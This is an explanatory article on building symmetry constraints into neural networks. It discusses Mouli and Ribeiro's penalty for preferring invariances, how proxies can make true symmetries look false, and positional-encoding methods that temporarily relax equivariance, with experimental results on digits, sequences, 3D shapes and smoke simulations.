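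The method builds this preference into the network's weights. A filter on a 3 by 3 patch of a color image has 27 weights, nine for each color. If quarter turns must not change its output, the four corner weights must be equal and so must the four edge weights, which leaves three free weights per color. If reordering the colors must not change its output, all three colors must share nine weights. Mouli and Ribeiro find such patterns by averaging all the transformations in a group, since the invariant patterns are exactly those the averaging leaves unchanged. They then divide the 27 dimensions into blocks that don't overlap.

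| Patterns in the block | Free weights | Penalty if the filter uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to turns and color reordering | 3 | 1 |
| Invariant to turns only | 6 | 2 |
| Invariant to color reordering only | 6 | 2 |
| Invariant to neither | 12 | 4 |

The least symmetric block that the filter uses determines the penalty, which is 3 if the filter uses both blocks of six. The blocks add up to 27, so the filter can still represent anything an ordinary filter can, which makes the constraint soft. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times a smooth version of the penalty. Mouli and Ribeiro try several values of λ and keep the largest one whose accuracy on held-out training data is within 5% of the best.

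### Digits and sequences

In the image experiments, the network had to identify a handwritten digit and any transformation that mattered in that task. Only those transformations varied in the training images, while every transformation varied in the test images. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. One data set contained only 3s and 4s, which don't resemble each other when rotated.

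| Transformations that don't matter | 3s and 4s, no penalty | 3s and 4s, penalty | All digits, no penalty | All digits, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, flips and colors | 49.5 | 94.9 | 11.9 | 65.0 |
| Turns and flips | 43.6 | 95.8 | 25.8 | 62.7 |
| Colors | 15.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 |
| None | 96.3 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 90.9 |

A network with all three invariances as hard constraints scored 97.2% on 3s and 4s in the first task. It scored 16.0% in the last task, because it could not identify transformations it was invariant to. The penalty worked well in both tasks.

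It worked less well on the full set of digits. Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but still counts as a 6 in this test. But in the first task, the network scored 97.8% on held-out images in their usual orientation and 65.0% on transformed ones. A fully invariant network would have scored about the same on both, so this one was still sensitive to the transformations. Orientation helps separate 6s from 9s in training but not in the test, so it was a proxy that made a required symmetry look false.

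In the sequence experiments, each input was a sequence of ten whole numbers between 1 and 99. The candidate symmetries were the 45 ways to swap two positions. In the first three tasks, the training sequences were always sorted, and the test sequences were shuffled in ways that didn't change the answer. In the fourth task, order always mattered, and training included all orders.

| Task | Transformer (%) | Best network that ignores order (%) | Mouli and Ribeiro's method (%) |
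|---|---|---|---|
| Add all ten numbers | 20.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Add all but the first | 12.2 | 10.7 | 42.1 |
| Add the even positions and subtract the odd ones | 0.9 | 1.0 | 71.9 |
| Count the numbers before the first one below 20 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 95.7 |

Mouli and Ribeiro describe their accuracy on new data as high in all tasks, but in one task it was only 42.1%. In that task, the network scored 98.1% on held-out sorted sequences and weaker penalties scored between 99% and 100%, so held-out accuracy was almost no help in choosing a penalty that would work on shuffled sequences. With no penalty, test accuracy averaged 80.4%, but the five runs varied so much that the difference from 42.1% is unreliable.

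Mouli and Ribeiro acknowledge that the subtraction task exposes a different weakness. The penalty depends on the number of blocks a network uses, not the sizes of the weights within them. Subtraction requires equal weights on all the odd positions, but the penalty can be just as low when those weights differ.

### When missing variation does matter

Assuming a symmetry holds because the data don't contradict it fails if the collectors left out something important. Suppose a data set of drugs contains only one mirror-image form of each molecule. Nothing in it contradicts reflection symmetry, so the method would keep that symmetry and predict the same effect for both forms, which would be wrong for ibuprofen.

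Mouli and Ribeiro's penalty can also fail to favor an intended feature over a proxy. Suppose the designer of the u and v model lists both sign flips. A linear model that is invariant to both can only output zero, so it can't fit the training data. Dropping either symmetry allows a perfect fit, and the penalty is 1 either way. The penalty discourages a mixture of u and v but doesn't favor u. Gradient descent would probably learn v, because v is larger.

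A proxy can make a true symmetry look false. Suppose a disease is equally likely on either side of the chest, but technicians usually put a dot in the left corner of X-rays from sick patients and in the right corner of the others. Mirror invariance is correct for the disease, but it prevents the network from using the dot's position. The held-out images come from the same clinic, so the dot's position predicts the disease in them too. If using it raises held-out accuracy from 85% to 95%, a method that chooses symmetries by held-out accuracy will reject mirror invariance.

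Listing the right symmetries may still not be enough if they interact with other transformations. In one of Mouli and Ribeiro's examples, a network must report whether a rod is upright or flat, regardless of sideways shifts. The total brightness of the image's middle row doesn't change when the rod shifts sideways, and it distinguishes the two cases when the rod starts in the center. But if someone shifts an upright rod sideways and then turns the image by 90 degrees, the rod lies flat above or below the middle row, and the total is zero. In a related experiment, a network that was strictly invariant to sideways shifts scored 100% in training and 75% in the test.

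Mouli and Ribeiro prove that this can't happen if the irrelevant transformations form a *normal subgroup*, meaning that applying a relevant transformation, then an irrelevant one, and then undoing the relevant one always gives another irrelevant transformation. The condition fails here because giving an image a quarter turn, shifting it sideways and turning it back gives a vertical shift, which wasn't on the list of irrelevant transformations. Adding vertical shifts to the list would solve the problem.

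A designer can at least check which variation is missing. Lawrence and colleagues transform half of a data set at random and train a classifier to recognize the transformed examples. If the data already contain all orientations equally, the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy. If every object has the same orientation and the group is the four quarter turns, a quarter of the transformed objects are unchanged, so the classifier can reach at most 87.5%. They found strongly preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules, catalysts and everyday objects.

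*A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning* (2021) similarly trains models to pick the real example from a set that includes transformed copies. It warns that filtering, such as when an instrument misses some events, can make a symmetric process look asymmetric, and includes a way to account for known filters.

Neither test shows why the variation is missing. Crystals may share an orientation because of a drawing convention, whereas a 6 has to be upright because it becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Lawrence and colleagues therefore also measure how well orientation alone predicts the label, but this cannot distinguish a proxy from a legitimate clue, because both predict the label in the available data. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note that assumptions about how data arose are often impossible to test with the data available.

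### Learning which symmetries to break

*Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, a later paper by Mouli and Ribeiro, replaces the list of groups with a list of equivalence relations, each of which specifies when two inputs count as alike. The method searches for the simplest causal model that links the label to the transformations that accompany changes in it. The classifier breaks only the symmetries under those transformations and keeps the others. Under certain identifiability conditions, it works equally well on the training and test distributions. Mouli and Ribeiro demonstrate the method on two physics tasks. The search still depends on which transformations accompany label changes in training, so a proxy that changes with the label could lead to the wrong choice of symmetries when the identifiability conditions don't hold.

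Other researchers avoid the economical assumption by using data that do vary. *HyperInvariances* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) trained one network that can produce feature extractors with different amounts of invariance to rotation and color. For a new task, the method adjusts only those amounts and a final layer. On rotated, colored Japanese characters, with 200 examples per class, it set invariance to 72% for rotation and 91% for color when the task was to recognize the character, and to 0% and 90% when the task was to predict the rotation. Accuracy was 54.2% on characters and 86.9% on rotation, compared with 48.0% and 83.0% for a network with fixed features.

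Here the labeled examples showed that rotation mattered in one task but not in the other. The examples could not have shown this directly if every character had been upright.

### Two reasons to loosen a constraint

A designer who has settled on a symmetry may still want the network to be able to break it. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, describe methods that add an unconstrained path beside each equivariant layer. The layer's output becomes

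f_eq(x) + λ · f_free(x),

where f_eq respects the symmetry, f_free is an ordinary layer and λ controls how much the ordinary layer contributes. Another method, RSteer, loosens the weight sharing inside the equivariant layer.

One reason to give an equivariant network an unconstrained path is that the symmetry may hold only partly, as with robots whose motors are uneven. The trained network then needs to keep that path, because a strictly equivariant network cannot represent the correct function.

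The other motive, which applies even when the symmetry is exact, is that strictly equivariant networks can be hard to train and sometimes stall where a less constrained network would keep improving. This may be why some equivariant policies for legged robots failed a basic walking test.

An invented example with two weights shows how temporarily relaxing a symmetry can help. Let the loss be (a² + b² − 1)² + 0.1(1 − a), and let the symmetry require b = 0. The best solution is near a = 1, b = 0, with a loss of about zero. If training starts near a = −1 with b fixed at zero, it stalls at a loss of about 0.2, because a would have to cross a hill in the loss at a = 0. If b can vary, a slight nudge lets the weights move around the hill along a circle until they reach a = 1, where b is zero again. The weights break the symmetry along the way, but the solution satisfies it, so the designer can then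 fix b at zero again.

Some earlier methods do this with ordinary dense layers, shrinking λ to zero by the end of training, but those layers can be large. In one network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, they increased the parameter count from 2.0 to 9.0 million and the time per pass through the data from 28 to 98 seconds.

### A reference signal that fades out

Michaeli and colleagues get a similar effect by changing only the input. They add a *positional encoding*, a signal that identifies positions or directions in a fixed coordinate frame. A rotation-invariant network that receives only an arrow x = (cos θ, sin θ) cannot detect the angle θ, since rotating the arrow changes θ. If the network also receives a second arrow, p = (0, 1), it can use the product x · p, because rotating both arrows together leaves the product unchanged. When p always points up, this product equals sin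 θ, which gives the network information about the first arrow's orientation. Multiplying p by λ and reducing λ to zero removes that information.

The same reasoning limits how far the network can depart from the symmetry. Rotating x alone has the same effect as rotating both x and p and then rotating p back, so the departure is at most 2λ‖p‖ times a factor for how much the network amplifies changes in its input. Michaeli and colleagues also let training adjust the signal's strength and add a small penalty on its size.

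The method raised the accuracy of the shape classifier, VN-PointNet, from 67.5% to 79.6% with almost no added parameters or training time. The dense layers reached 74.0%. The researchers rotated the shapes at random in both training and testing, so absolute orientation carried no information about the category. The gain must therefore have come from easier training. On a stronger network, VN-DGCNN, accuracy was 88.3% without the method and 88.2% or 88.6% with it, depending on how the signal entered the network. In predicting the motion of charged particles, the method reduced error from 44.3 to 41.9, but the runs varied by about 1.5.

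When the designer removes the signal, an improvement that came from fitting a real asymmetry should disappear, while one that came from easier training should remain. Michaeli and colleagues tested this on simulated smoke, where the buoyancy depends on where the smoke enters and so breaks the rotational symmetry. A strict network had an error of 81.2 on later moments of the training simulations and 59.8 on new simulations. The errors were 79.6 and 58.5 when the network kept the signal, and 79.8 and 58.2 when the researchers phased it out. Most of the small improvement remained without the signal, which suggests that it came from easier training even though the symmetry was inexact. RSteer, which keeps its freedom to break the symmetry, did slightly better, with errors of 79.4 and 58.0.

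### Whether the proxy comes back

An unconstrained path can fit a proxy as easily as a real asymmetry. For example, the u and v model with v = 3u can be made invariant to flipping v and then given a side path that contributes 0.1 · b · v. After gradient descent from zero, the proxy supplies about 8% of the output, and when the proxy reverses, the output is 0.83u instead of u. With a scale of 1 instead of 0.1, the model is unconstrained again and relies mostly on the proxy. Removing the path with scale 0.1 after training leaves 0.92u, and further training under the strict constraint brings this back to u.

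Michaeli and colleagues ran a direct test with Rapidash, a network for three-dimensional shapes, on ModelNet40, whose objects are mostly upright. One version received each object's rotation as an extra input, both in training and afterward, so it could work out the object's original orientation. In the test with random rotations, the researchers left the new rotation out of that input.

| Version of Rapidash | Usual orientation (%) | Random rotation (%) |
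|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Dense layers during training only | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Positional encoding during training only | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Orientation input kept after training | 88.0 | 14.8 |

Keeping the orientation input gained 4.3 points on objects in their usual orientation but lost 68.8 points on rotated ones. The model's reliance on the proxy had almost fully returned. Phasing out the orientation input kept about one point of the gain without the loss on rotated objects, although one point is close to the variation between runs.

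Keeping the path reduced accuracy much less in an image classifier designed to ignore shifts. With a permanent positional encoding, the classifier's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.4% on ImageNet but fell to 70.3% on shifted images. Phasing the encoding out gave 71.1% on both the original and shifted images. Position within a photograph is probably a weaker clue to its category than orientation is for ModelNet40 objects.

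Removing the path works only if the network can perform well without it. When Michaeli and colleagues fixed the signal's strength instead of letting training adjust it, VN-PointNet came to depend on the signal, and its accuracy collapsed when the signal was removed. Removing the path also can't eliminate a proxy that respects the symmetry.

The hardest case is a task where a real asymmetry and a proxy both break the same symmetry, because removing the path that lets the network break it would stop the network from learning either one. The smoke experiment has a real asymmetry, but its two test sets don't appear to change how buoyancy depends on where the smoke enters, so they can't be used to tell whether a network that keeps the path has learned the physics or memorized what usually happens at each position.
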